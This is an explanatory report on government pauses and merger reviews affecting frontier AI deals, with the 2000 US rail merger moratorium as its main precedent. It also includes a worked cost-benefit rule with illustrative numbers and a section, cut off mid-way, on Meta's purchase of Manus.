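# Temporary government blocks on mergers and partnerships in frontier AI: reasons and economic effects

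## What a pause on AI deals is and how merger review works

A pause on an AI deal is a temporary legal bar on completing a merger, investment or partnership while a government decides whether to allow it. The deals involve frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training and running those models takes a lot of compute (chips, data centres and cloud capacity), and a few large technology companies both supply the compute and invest in the developers that buy it. Governments mostly handle such ties through merger control, the law under which an authority reviews a deal and may set conditions for it or forbid it. They could also order a moratorium, a general pause on every deal of a given kind in the sector for a set time, regardless of its merits.

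As far as public records show, no government had imposed a general pause on AI deals by December 2026. Predictions about the effects of such a pause must therefore rely on individual AI deals that authorities blocked or delayed, and on pauses in other industries.

### The deals at issue

The simplest case is a full acquisition, such as the purchase of Run:ai, a startup whose software divides computing work among chips, by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), Nvidia was still contesting in court that year whether the European Commission had the power to review the purchase.

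In a joint venture, companies create and share a new business. The closest example in frontier AI is Stargate. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) describes it as a project backed by SoftBank, Oracle and MGX that lets OpenAI build more computing capacity.

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI has combined a minority stake with an exclusive contract. After OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation, Microsoft held about 27% of the company. Microsoft had also been OpenAI's only supplier of compute. The two companies later replaced that exclusivity with a right of first refusal, which let Microsoft claim new compute business before OpenAI took it elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025.

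A large company can also license a startup's technology and hire its key staff without buying the startup. This is a licence-and-hire deal, which lawyers call a reverse acquihire. In a $20 billion deal, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a startup that makes chips for running AI models, and hired its leaders. The deal triggered no merger filing.

The authorities' powers depend on the form of a deal. Vaithyanathan points out that minority stakes, exclusive licences and compute commitments can give an investor much of what an acquisition would, including board influence and priority access, without any duty to notify a government.

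### The legal tests

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, forbids an acquisition that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, the Justice Department must show a "reasonable probability" of such harm, meaning more than a mere possibility. The government does not have to prove that the harm is certain.

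Under the EU Merger Regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2004), the European Commission must forbid a deal that "would significantly impede effective competition", in particular by creating or strengthening a dominant position. In draft guidelines published in April 2026, the Commission kept this test but told officials to give adequate weight to scale, innovation and investment. Goodwin notes that the draft also lists minority stakes that do not give control as a possible source of harm.

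Under either test, a deal between direct rivals can fail because it leaves customers with fewer alternatives. A deal between a supplier and its customer can fail because of foreclosure, which means cutting rivals off from something they need to compete. For instance, a cloud company that bought a frontier developer might charge competing developers more for compute.

Neither test mentions the safety of AI systems. US agencies have historically considered only competition when analyzing mergers, although Chambers reports that officials under both the Biden and second Trump administrations suggested they might weigh other concerns.

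### Waiting periods and injunctions in the United States

The mildest kind of pause is automatic. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR), the parties to a large enough deal must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days before closing, or 15 days for cash tender offers and some bankruptcy sales. In 2026, the rule applies to deals worth more than $133.9 million, but it covers those worth up to $535.5 million only if the companies also meet a size test. If neither agency acts during the wait, the parties may then close without formal approval. Parties who close early risk a penalty of up to $54,540 a day. To give the agency more time, they can withdraw and resubmit the filing once, which adds 30 days.

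The agency reviewing the deal can extend the wait by issuing a second request, which demands documents, data and written answers and opens an in-depth investigation. According to the FTC, the companies cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied and then waited a further period, typically 30 days. The total wait has no fixed limit and depends largely on the companies. A typical response runs to millions of pages and may take several months, and the companies can agree with the agency to wait longer. In 2026 the Justice Department announced a "targeted" second request, which lawyers quoted in Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* saw as a friendlier stance towards business.

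After that point, the agencies need a court order to keep a deal from closing. A federal district court can issue a preliminary injunction, which blocks the deal until there is a ruling on the merits. The Justice Department must persuade the court that its chance of winning and the threat of irreparable harm outweigh the harm to the companies. The FTC may face a lower standard, since it only has to show that an injunction would serve the public interest in light of its likely success. The FTC used to hold its own administrative trial alongside the court case, but Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reported that by September 2026 the agency had moved to challenging mergers only in federal court. State attorneys general, customers and competitors can also sue, though private suits are rare. Some disputes end without a ruling because the companies drop the deal once they learn that a challenge is likely.

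How much the agencies learn in the first 30 days depends on the filing form, which has changed twice since the start of 2025. The FTC introduced a much longer form in February 2025. Business groups including the US Chamber of Commerce sued, and a federal district court in Texas struck it down on 12 February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026), the court held that the FTC could demand the extra information only if the benefits reasonably outweighed the costs. The court counted about $139.3 million a year in additional fees. It found little benefit, because the FTC had not identified a single illegal merger in the old form's 46-year history that the new one would have prevented, and 92% of reported deals prompt no investigation or further request.

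On 19 March, an appeals court refused to keep the longer form in effect during the FTC's appeal, so the old form came back. Mondaq's *FTC Delays Ongoing HSR Litigation* (2026) reports that the appeal is on hold through 31 December 2026. The FTC aims to publish any new proposal by the end of the year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026).

The ruling did not change the waiting period or the second request, but it means the agencies get less information about AI deals early on. The longer form had required details of supply relationships, products in development that did not yet earn revenue, and minority holders with influence over the company. These details are directly relevant to ties between cloud companies and AI developers. In March 2026 the agencies asked for public comment on whether a future form should also cover reverse acquihires and non-exclusive licences.

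### Bans on closing and separation orders in Europe

The European Commission can hold up a deal without a court order. Article 7 of the Merger Regulation bars companies from carrying out a deal above the EU turnover thresholds until the Commission clears it or grants an exception. A deal meets the main threshold if the companies have a combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. A deal can also qualify under a lower set of thresholds if the companies have substantial sales in at least three member states.

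The Commission has 25 working days for a first review, and more than 90% of cases end there, according to the European Commission's *Mergers procedures*. An in-depth investigation can take up to 90 more working days. Offers of remedies and agreed extensions can lengthen the first stage to 35 working days and the second to 125, and the Commission can suspend the deadline when a company is responsible for missing information. If the Commission misses its own deadline, the deal counts as cleared. Companies that object to a decision must challenge it in the EU courts, whereas in the United States the government must sue to block a deal.

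In Britain, companies can complete a deal without notifying the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) or waiting for its review. According to The Legal 500, an automatic bar on completion normally begins only when the CMA opens its second, in-depth phase. Stratakis and Freedman (2025), in *Merger Control 2025*, put the standard first phase at up to 40 working days. Large digital companies that the CMA has designated for special regulation must wait five working days after the CMA accepts a filing before completing a deal.

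The CMA orders the businesses in a completed merger to stay separate so that the merger can still be reversed. It can do so as soon as it has reasonable grounds to suspect that they have merged or plan to, and the CMA's *Interim measures in merger investigations* (2025) says that companies usually get one working day to comment on the draft order. The order lasts until the case ends unless the CMA lifts it sooner, and a breach can bring a fine of up to 5% of worldwide turnover. The summary version of *Interim measures in merger investigations* for businesses lists the standard terms. The businesses must keep their brands and sales apart, retain important staff, share no confidential information and move no employees from one to the other. The ban on moving employees could be the most restrictive term in an AI deal, since the researchers may be much of what the buyer is paying for. The CMA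 has four months to take up a completed merger, according to The Global Legal Post.

### Call-ins, security reviews and general pauses

Turnover thresholds exempt purchases of young companies that have little revenue. Some authorities can call in such a deal, which means they can demand to review it even though it falls below the threshold. Brazil's competition authority did this with Microsoft's licence-and-hire deal with the AI startup Inflection because it considered the deal similar in substance to an ordinary acquisition. Italy used its own call-in power on Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai and referred the case to the European Commission. Nvidia is challenging that referral in court, and the judgment will affect how many small technology deals the Commission can review. Once an authority has called in a deal, the review follows its ordinary timetable. US agencies do not need a call-in power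 because they can investigate and sue over a deal of any size.

National-security reviews depend on who is buying and where the technology would go. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment, a group of government departments, examines foreign purchases of US businesses and can suspend a deal while it does so. It has 45 days for a review and normally 45 more for an investigation, after which the president has 15 days to decide. Separate rules cover US investment abroad. The Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule open for comment until 7 December 2026, would require US investors to report some deals with foreign companies in listed technologies and forbid others.

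A general pause is the most restrictive option. Its wording would determine how long it lasted and whether it covered all five kinds of deal or only acquisitions. In a licensed industry, a regulator may be able to impose one, as the US rail regulator did for large rail mergers in 2000. Banking, telecommunications and energy also have US regulators whose approval a merger may need. AI has no such regulator, so a general pause on AI deals would probably require an act of Congress. A 2022 bill in Congress would have extended the initial HSR waiting period from 30 days to 120 for most deals, in every sector.

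### Which deals each power reaches

Definitions limit these powers at least as much as deadlines do. The HSR Act covers acquisitions of voting shares, assets and interests in unincorporated businesses. A non-exclusive licence combined with job offers does not clearly fit any of these categories, so many licence-and-hire deals go unreported, though Goodwin describes the legal question as unsettled. EU law requires a lasting change of control, and control means the possibility of decisive influence through shares, assets or a contract. Britain sets a lower threshold, material influence, which the law firm Willkie says generally covers any stake of 25% or more and can cover a smaller one that comes with a board seat.

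| Power | Full acquisition | Joint venture | Minority stake | Exclusive contract | Licence-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSR wait and second request | Above the size thresholds | Some; unincorporated ventures only if one party takes control | Corporate shares above the thresholds, with an exemption for passive holdings up to 10% | No, for an ordinary supply contract | Usually not |
| US court injunction | At any size | Yes | Yes | Possible, as a restraint of trade | Possible, but untried |
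| EU ban on closing | Above the turnover thresholds | If it works as a lasting, independent business | Only with decisive influence | Only with decisive influence | Only if it transfers control of a business or part of one |
| UK separation order | Yes | If it brings businesses under common ownership or control | From material influence upwards | Only if it contributes to material influence | Possible; the CMA reviewed Microsoft and Inflection |
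| Call-in | Below the thresholds | If national law treats it as a merger | If national law treats it as a merger | If national law treats it as a merger | Yes, in Brazil |
| US foreign-investment review | If the buyer is foreign | If a foreign partner gains control of a US business | Some foreign stakes in sensitive businesses | Only if it gives a foreign company control | Only if it gives a foreign company control |

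### Pause, prohibition and unwinding

A pause postpones closing and leaves the outcome open. A prohibition is a final decision against the deal. In the EU, the Commission declares the deal incompatible with the common market, and in the United States, a court issues a permanent injunction or the companies abandon the deal. An unwinding order comes after closing. The Commission can require companies to dissolve a merger or sell all the shares and assets they acquired, to restore the earlier situation. If they closed while the pause was in force, the transaction's legal validity depends on the Commission's later decision.

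US agencies face no time limit for challenging a completed deal, but a late challenge is hard to win. The FTC sued Meta over its 2012 purchase of Instagram and its 2014 purchase of WhatsApp. It lost in November 2025, when a judge found that it had not proved Meta held a monopoly, and it appealed in January 2026. Waiting periods exist largely because completed mergers are hard to undo. Before 1976, companies did not have to announce mergers in advance, so the agencies often had to challenge deals that had already closed. Reformers compared undoing one to "trying to unscramble an omelet", according to the Congressional Research Service.

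### Four views on using these powers

Supporters of a general pause argue that reviewing deals one at a time misses how power builds up across many of them, and that governments should temporarily stop large deals while they write better rules. The national-security argument for pauses is that a sale or partnership could give a rival state advanced models, chips or expertise before anyone has examined the deal. Defenders of deal-by-deal review say an authority should have to make a case against each deal, because some AI deals harm competition while others give a developer the money and compute it needs to compete. Advocates of faster clearance see delay as the main harm, because it ties up capital, unsettles staff and makes it harder for founders and investors to sell a startup.

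## The case for a general pause, and the rail merger moratorium of 2000

The argument for a general pause starts from deals that authorities reviewed but did not block. In 2024 the CMA examined three arrangements between large technology companies and AI developers, and none went beyond a first review. Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic fell outside the CMA's powers because Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and the two companies together did not have a 25% share of supply in any market. The CMA decided that Microsoft and Mistral, a French developer, remained distinct businesses. It accepted that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff could amount to an acquisition, but closed the case because it foresaw no material loss of competition in chatbots or AI models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, published an essay complaining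 that the agency "simply threw in the towel".

Each decision may well have been legally correct. Critics complain that nobody was required to consider the deals' combined effect, and that by the time it shows up in market shares, it will be too late to reverse.

### Why critics think deal-by-deal review comes too late

The free-expression group Article 19 makes the fullest case for this view in *CMA's invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024), which Foxglove, the Open Markets Institute and other campaigners also signed. They cite evidence from the US search case that Google spent more than $20 billion a year on partnerships and exclusive deals. They argue that enforcers could have stopped those deals early, and that even if enforcers win in court now, the monopoly will be slow and expensive to break up. They expect the same in AI, where the large companies could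 entrench themselves "in a way that will be very hard to unpick later".

AI Now's essay also argues that merger review usually starts from market shares, which are not worth measuring in a young market. The institute puts more weight on who controls the chips, compute and data that every later competitor will need, which current sales do not measure. These critics fear outcomes like the FTC's failed case against Meta over its purchase of Instagram, although a defender of the purchase would count the ruling as evidence that the purchase did no lasting harm.

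The combined effect of many deals is harder to dismiss. Article 19 and its co-signatories cite the CMA's count of at least 90 partnerships between AI developers and six companies: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Nvidia. Microsoft's €15 million investment in Mistral looks trivial by itself, but Microsoft also put $13 billion into OpenAI, paid Inflection $620 million for a licence and invested $1.5 billion in G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. An official who reviews only the Mistral stake has no reason to consider these deals together.

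Ninety partnerships are also far more than an authority can investigate in depth, so it has to choose among them, and companies can sign contracts faster than its staff can read them. The campaigners put little emphasis on this argument and tell the CMA that it already has all the powers it needs. The rail regulator discussed later in this section relied on the argument much more heavily.

Some of the early ties have loosened without a government order. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which the campaigners put at 49% in 2024, had shrunk to about 27% by late 2025, and Microsoft had lost its hold on OpenAI's compute business. A stake of that size still gives it influence, but the change is evidence against the idea that agreements made in an industry's first years are permanent.

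### What the critics ask for

Hardly any of these critics want a moratorium. Article 19 and its allies asked the CMA to open formal first-phase investigations into all three arrangements and to unwind any that proved anticompetitive. They also want fair-access rules, compulsory licensing and, if necessary, "full corporate quarantines". Their model is the 1956 settlement between the Justice Department and the telephone monopoly AT&T, which kept AT&T out of computing and opened more than 7,000 of its patents to competitors for free. Research they cite found that patenting in the affected fields rose by 25% relative to similar fields over the next five years. This is decent evidence that tough antitrust action can help innovation, but it is not evidence about pauses, because the settlement opened up technology that a monopolist already owned and delayed no merger.

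AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* calls for heightened scrutiny of mergers, acquisitions and partnerships involving the largest cloud companies or private-equity firms. It also calls for bright-line rules to stop the cloud companies from favouring their own products. Such rules forbid a type of conduct outright, so enforcers need not prove harm each time. The most drastic proposal is structural separation, which could mean barring cloud companies from the market for AI models, or chip designers from investing in AI developers. For the deals it covered, separation would be stricter than any pause because it would be permanent. AI Now Institute's *Tackle Corporate Concentration Across the Entire AI Stack* justifies such measures on the grounds that companies use mergers and "circular spending deals", in which money moves around among the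 same firms, to consolidate power at every level of the industry.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the best-known critic of these partnerships in Congress, has mostly asked for information about them. In April 2025 she and Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Microsoft and Google asking for details of their arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Her merger bills, described below, were not about AI.

The case for a general pause on AI deals therefore has to be built from the premises of people who are asking for something else. They don't explain why an authority should stop every deal when it could examine each one more closely. The best answer is that new rules take a year or more to write, and companies that expect stricter rules have a strong reason to sign deals before then. A pause keeps the market as it is while the rules are being written.

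### When a pause would be worth its cost

Some of the deals caught by a pause will be harmless, and delaying them costs something. For the average deal, the pause pays when

p × d × H > (1 − p) × c × T

Here p is the share of deals that are harmful, d is the chance that the pause stops a harmful deal which ordinary review would have missed, and H is the harm avoided when that happens. The monthly cost of delaying a harmless deal is c, and T is the length of the pause in months.

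The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the rule. Suppose one deal in ten is harmful (p = 0.1), a harmful deal does $5 billion of damage, delay costs $20 million a month, and the pause lasts 12 months. The expected cost is 0.9 × $20 million × 12, or $216 million per deal. The pause fails if d is 0.3, because the expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.3 × $5 billion, or $150 million, but it passes if d is 0.5, which raises the benefit to $250 million. The break-even d is about 0.43. With d at 0.3, a pause of up to about eight months would pass, provided the shorter pause still achieved that d.

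That proviso matters because a pause alone only delays a harmful merger, which can still close a year later under the old rules. The value of d depends on whether the government uses the time to write better rules, and on whether companies can meanwhile get what they want through a contract that the pause does not cover.

The joint effects that critics describe should be counted in H. If each new partnership does more damage because of those already in place, an estimate of H for one deal alone will be too low. It could be many times too low, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the error.

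### How the rail moratorium came about

The closest precedent comes from American railroads. In March 2000 the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that regulates them, stopped all mergers between the largest railroads for 15 months.

The order followed two decades of consolidation. In the U.S. Senate's *Oversight Hearing on the STB's Moratorium on Major Rail Mergers* (2000), Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison counted 63 Class I (the largest) railroads in 1976 and seven in 2000. The merger rules dated from the early 1980s, when the industry had too much track and the government wanted railroads to combine and shed some of it. By the late 1990s there was little left to shed, and the mergers had started to go badly. After Union Pacific took over Southern Pacific, rail service around Houston broke down, which Hutchison cited an estimate as having cost American businesses $1 billion. CSX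 and Norfolk Southern had bought and divided the eastern railroad Conrail, and Senator Jay Rockefeller said both were now worth less than they had paid for it.

On 20 December 1999 two more railroads, Burlington Northern Santa Fe (BNSF) and Canadian National (CN), announced a $19 billion merger that would have created the largest railroad on the continent. They had handled their own earlier mergers better than most and saw no reason to wait for competitors that had not, but their customers were less sure. *Blast from the Past* (Foran and Merisalo, 2025) reprints interviews from that winter. In one, a manager at an Oregon steelmaker said that customers wanted to know within a day or two when a rail car would arrive, but got closer to ten days.

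During four days of hearings at the Surface Transportation Board, the heads of the other large railroads testified that if BNSF and CN merged, they would have to find partners too. The threat was credible, since Union Pacific had bought Southern Pacific in response to the merger that created BNSF. The board's three members concluded in *Public Views on Major Rail Consolidations* (2000) that "the mere consideration of any major merger now would likely generate responsive proposals", and that six large railroads in the United States and Canada could become two. They therefore declined to judge the merger of BNSF and CN on its own merits.

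BNSF and CN suggested that the board could work out any new requirements while it reviewed their case. The board replied that it might then be reviewing merger proposals from at least four of the six railroads at once, each with massive filings, and none of the companies would know what they had to prove. It said the whole process would quite likely have to start again once the rules were settled.

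The board set the moratorium at 450 days, the time it allowed itself to write the rules. It planned 20 days to publish a first notice, 60 for comments, 120 to draft a proposal, 100 for another round of comments and 150 to finish. Until then, the railroads had to suspend work on any "major transaction", a category the board's regulations already defined, and the board would accept no filings for one. Linda Morgan, who chaired the board, wanted two years because she thought anything less would block the BNSF merger without giving the industry time to settle. Vice Chairman Burkes thought two years was much too long because it would add to the uncertainty for shippers deciding where to build or whether to sign long contracts.

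The merging companies also argued that delay would deprive their customers of the benefits of a single network. The board answered that railroads could get much of the same benefit from alliances, such as the one CN already had with a smaller railroad, Kansas City Southern. It added that General Motors and United Parcel Service, two of the merging railroads' biggest customers, did not want the deal to go ahead at that time.

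Some support for the moratorium was self-interested. According to FreightWaves' *STB Urged to Declare Moratorium on Rail Mergers*, competing railroads urged the halt, and executives from CSX, Norfolk Southern and Union Pacific testified against a merger that would have given them a larger competitor. But unions, many shippers and the Departments of Agriculture and Defense also wanted mergers stopped, so the rivals' self-interest doesn't fully explain the support. A pause on AI deals would attract similar supporters, because any developer that had already secured its funding and compute would gain from a rule that kept others from doing so.

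### The court challenge and the abandoned merger

The chief executives of BNSF and CN told Congress that the board had exceeded its powers and prejudged their deal, as FreightWaves' *CN, BNSF Take STB Moratorium Ruling Fight to Congress* reports. The railroads also sued. According to the D.C. Circuit's *W. Coal Traffic League v. Surface Transp. Bd. & USA* (2000), they argued that the law gave the board 30 days to reject an incomplete application, a year to take evidence on a complete one, and 90 more days to decide. They said the board could not escape these deadlines by refusing to accept the application at all.

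On 14 July 2000 the court upheld the moratorium by two votes to one. The majority applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. It found no sign of bad faith and thought the board had shown a reasonable need for delay. Judge David Sentelle dissented. CNNfn's *Merger derailment upheld* (2000) quotes his view that Congress could not have set deadlines to speed up mergers while leaving the board free to block filings through "a power nowhere expressly granted".

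Sentelle's argument would be harder to rebut today. The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. An agency that relied on a general mandate to halt AI deals would have a weak case.

Six days after the ruling, the two railroads called off the merger. According to Lang's *BNSF, CN Derail Merger Plan*, their chief executives said shareholders should not have to bear the risk of waiting up to two and a half years for a decision. An ordinary review could take 16 months, so the moratorium accounted for only part of that wait, but it was enough to end the deal.

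Nobody can know whether that merger would have done more harm than good. If it was harmless, its loss was a cost that the decision rule above leaves out, because the rule assumes that a delayed deal eventually closes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pause permanently ends one in ten harmless deals, each worth $1 billion to the public. That adds 0.9 × 0.1 × $1 billion, or $90 million, to the cost of the pause, raising the total to $306 million, so the pause that passed with d at 0.5 now fails.

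### Share prices and investment

The Surface Transportation Board expected the moratorium to reassure investors. Rail shares had been falling, and fell sharply after the BNSF announcement. The board quoted analysts at several investment banks who predicted that a delay would raise rail share prices. Advisers to the merging companies objected that no one could say what was driving the prices, since shares in other "old economy" businesses were falling too.

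Shares in all the big American railroads rose on the day of the court ruling. CNNfn reported in the early afternoon that Union Pacific was up 4.7%, CSX 2.4% and Norfolk Southern 0.4%. BNSF and CN, which had just lost in court, also gained, with BNSF up 1.2% and CN's New York shares up 0.6%. One analyst upgraded CN because it could now concentrate on running its railroad. These figures cover only a few hours of trading and are not adjusted for the rest of the market. They also reflect what shareholders wanted, which may not have been what was good for customers.

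*The Stock Price Performance of Railroad Companies Associated with Mergers and Acquisitions*, a 1999 study, is more careful but covers only earlier mergers. It found that shareholders of the acquired companies and of other railroads gained significantly, while the buyers' shareholders gained nothing. Gains for rivals can be a sign that investors expect weaker competition and higher prices. By 2000 investors seem to have become more worried about service failures and a rushed final round of deals.

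Nobody appears to have measured how the moratorium affected investment. At the U.S. Senate hearing, Hutchison worried that leaving BNSF and CN "in limbo" could make them less willing to spend on infrastructure. The board, by contrast, feared that a new round of mergers would discourage the investment railroads needed for track and equipment. For AI, the lack of such a measurement is the precedent's most serious weakness, because AI developers depend on outside capital far more than railroads did.

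### The rules of 2001 and the merger now under review

The board issued its new rules on 11 June 2001, within the 15 months. No one challenged them in court, according to the Surface Transportation Board (2001). Isidore (2001) reported in *Rail mergers get tougher* that the board had concluded the industry no longer needed mergers to get rid of excess capacity.

The text in the Federal Register (2001) reverses the presumption in favour of large mergers. Applicants must offer measures that enhance competition, whereas previously they only had to preserve it. They must also show that they could not get the same benefits by other means, such as joint marketing agreements, and file a plan for keeping service running while the networks combine. The board then monitors the merged company for at least five years.

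The most interesting change for AI is in how the board treats other companies' deals. Heavy Duty Trucking's *STB Asks for Public Comment on Rail Merger Rule Changes* (2000) reported that the board planned to drop its "one case at a time" rule. Under the 2001 rules, applicants must predict which mergers their own is likely to provoke and explain what the industry would look like if all of them went through. Article 19 asked the CMA for something very similar, a review of the partnerships' collective effect. A merger authority could adopt such a requirement without stopping any deals, although rail regulators needed a pause to write theirs before the next wave of mergers.

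That wave did not arrive when the halt ended, though many people had expected it to. One analyst had told CNNfn that a final round of deals could come within six months. According to Foran and Merisalo, the application that Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern filed in December 2025 was the first for a major rail merger since the new rules.

An exemption in the rules may help explain why. The board let mergers involving Kansas City Southern, the smallest of the large railroads, use the old standard unless someone showed that they should not. In 2021 both CN and Canadian Pacific tried to buy it. The board applied the new rules to CN's offer and refused to let CN use a voting trust, which would have paid Kansas City Southern's shareholders before the review was over. CN's deal collapsed. Canadian Pacific's offer kept the exemption, and the board approved it in 2023, so the 2001 rules did not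 govern the large merger that went through in those years. But the two offers also differed in other ways, above all because CN's network overlapped more with Kansas City Southern's.

The proposed $85 billion merger of Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern will be the first full test of the merger rules adopted after the moratorium. The Surface Transportation Board accepted a revised application on 28 May 2026 but immediately suspended the case until the companies supplied more information, according to its *STB Accepts UP-NS Merger Application for Consideration* (2026). It restarted the review on 18 August and stressed that this was not a ruling on the merits, according to its *STB Adopts Procedural Schedule for Consideration of UP-NS Merger* (2026). Union Pacific (2026) announced that in September the board unanimously refused opponents' requests to dismiss the application. Final briefs are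 due on 28 May 2027, and a decision is due within 90 days of the close of the record, according to Rocker's *Timeline Set for UP-NS Merger Decision* (2026). The ordinary review of this one merger will therefore last longer than the moratorium did.

### Moratorium and merger-ban bills that failed

Members of Congress have proposed several merger pauses and bans since the late 1990s, and none of those described here became law.

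In 1999, the year before the rail moratorium, Senator Paul Wellstone proposed an 18-month moratorium on mergers between large agricultural companies while a commission studied concentration in the industry. The Senate rejected it 71 to 27. Senator Cory Booker and Representative Mark Pocan revived the idea in 2018, adding food manufacturers and grocery chains, but their bill never reached a vote. These are the proposals most like the rail moratorium, because they combined a pause in one sector with a plan to use the time.

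The Pandemic Anti-Monopoly Act, which Warren and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in April 2020, would have covered the whole economy. It would have stopped mergers involving companies with more than $100 million in revenue, among others, on the theory that large firms would buy up small ones weakened by the pandemic. The halt would have lasted until the FTC's members agreed unanimously that small businesses, workers and consumers were no longer in severe financial distress.

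Two later bills proposed bans rather than a pause. In 2021 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed banning all mergers and acquisitions by companies worth more than $100 billion, which would have covered Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Warren's Prohibiting Anticompetitive Mergers Act of 2022 would have banned deals worth more than $5 billion, along with smaller ones that gave the merged company too large a market share. It would also have let the agencies reject mergers without going to court. A limit on deal size suits ordinary takeovers better than AI partnerships. The critics regard Microsoft's licence from Inflection as one of the worst cases, but it was worth only $620 million.

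### Whether a temporary pause stays temporary

The board set a 15-month limit on the rail moratorium and finished a few days early. This is evidence against a common objection to moratoriums, that governments find them easy to start and hard to end.

It could do so because the agency that ordered the halt also wrote the new rules, on a schedule that set a number of days for each step. Congress, by contrast, passed no law to fix the rail industry's competition problems during the 15 months, although Hutchison and Rockefeller both said at the Senate hearing that legislators should use the time to do so. Rockefeller also warned against treating the moratorium as another excuse to leave everything to the board. An AI moratorium that ended only when Congress had passed comprehensive legislation could last a very long time. The 2020 bill had a similar weakness, because a single FTC commissioner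 could have kept the ban in force. A fixed expiry date that only a new law could extend would solve most of this problem.

The rail case supports a subtler version of the objection. The halt expired on time, but the heavier burden of proof that came out of it has been in force for 25 years. Whether that is a fault depends on one's view of large rail mergers. Supporters of a pause on AI deals would presumably see permanent new rules as its purpose, and companies deciding whether to oppose a pause should assume that the rules will outlast it.

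### How far AI resembles the railroads

The AI industry most resembles the railroads in how rivals respond to each other. In both, a few large companies dominate and watch each other's deals. The railroads said openly that one merger would force them into more. The cloud companies have been less explicit, but Article 19 cites a 2019 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer worried that the company was years behind its competitors in machine learning. Microsoft's chief executive replied that this was why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. When deals provoke other deals, a regulator who reviews them one at a time will always be assessing a market that is about to change.

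In other respects the railroads were a much easier case. Baratta (2026) explains in *Regulators Finally Poised to Review America's Biggest Rail Merger* that the Surface Transportation Board has the final say over rail mergers and applies a public-interest test as well as a competition test. AI has no such regulator. The board also had recent evidence of damage from mergers it had approved itself, whereas the harm that critics expect from AI partnerships lies mostly in the future. Under the decision rule, the board's evidence gave it grounds for a high p, and its authority to rewrite the merger rules gave it grounds for a high d.

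Time also matters more in AI than in rail, where a network changes little in 15 months. Inflection released a model meant to compete with OpenAI's and Google's. Only weeks later its staff left for Microsoft, and the company then turned to testing and tuning models for other businesses. A developer that has to wait 15 months for money or compute may have nothing left to sell by the end, so c could be high in AI and rise with every month of the pause.

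The hardest difference to overcome is the form of the deals. The rail board could limit its moratorium to mergers of Class I railroads, and it recommended alliances as a safer way to get the same benefits. In AI, critics object to the alliances themselves, which take the form of minority stakes, cloud contracts and licences with job offers attached. A moratorium that stopped only mergers, as the rail order did, would miss nearly all of the deals in Article 19's submission. One that covered those deals would also have to stop ordinary commercial contracts, including those through which young AI companies rent the computers they run on.

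## The case for pauses on national-security grounds

Governments can already stop an AI deal on national-security grounds alone. In a security review, officials ask who would end up with the technology, the data and the staff, and whether a rival state could make use of them. They do not have to define a market or predict prices, as they might in a competition review.

### The argument as governments make it

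The argument assumes that AI is a strategic asset. According to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a client note from the law firm O'Melveny, the United States and China both treat AI supremacy as a core national-security objective. The United States has restricted chip exports and outbound investment to hold back Chinese AI, while China has put more weight on home-grown technology in its latest Five-Year Plan.

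Governments also argue that a sale can transfer things they can never get back. They can order a buyer to return shares, but they cannot erase what its engineers have learned about a product or be sure that nobody kept a copy of the code. User data and experienced staff are just as hard to recover. When President Biden restricted US investment in Chinese AI in 2023, he wrote in the order that American investors bring a company managerial help, contacts and access to talent as well as money, which would mean that even a minority stake can strengthen a rival.

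The competition tests used in merger review cannot measure harm to national security, so a foreign buyer with no competing product may pass them easily, no matter how sensitive the technology is.

If a government could fully reverse a dangerous sale later, it would gain little by stopping the sale in advance. Assuming officials would identify the danger either way, the advantage of a pause before closing over an order to unwind the deal afterwards is roughly

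q × L × (1 − r)

The security value of a pause is qL(1 − r), where q is the chance that the deal is dangerous, L is the loss if the technology stays with the buyer, and r is the share of that loss that unwinding the deal would recover. In a hypothetical deal with a 5% chance of a $10 billion loss, of which unwinding would recover 60%, a pause is worth $200 million. That exceeds the $80 million cost of a four-month wait at $20 million a month. If unwinding would recover 90% of the loss, the pause is worth only $50 million, which is less than it costs. The security case therefore depends on r, which is high for shares and probably very low for know-how.

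### Meta's purchase of Manus

The best test so far is China's order against Meta's purchase of Manus. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. The company started in Wuhan and Beijing and became famous in March 2025 for what it called the first general AI agent. An investment by the American venture firm Benchmark led to a US Treasury inquiry, according to *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026), an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. In summer 2025, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and dismantled its operations in China.

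Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for a reported $2 billion or more. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain (Fortune, *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’*, 2025). The deal closed within days, without a Chinese security review.

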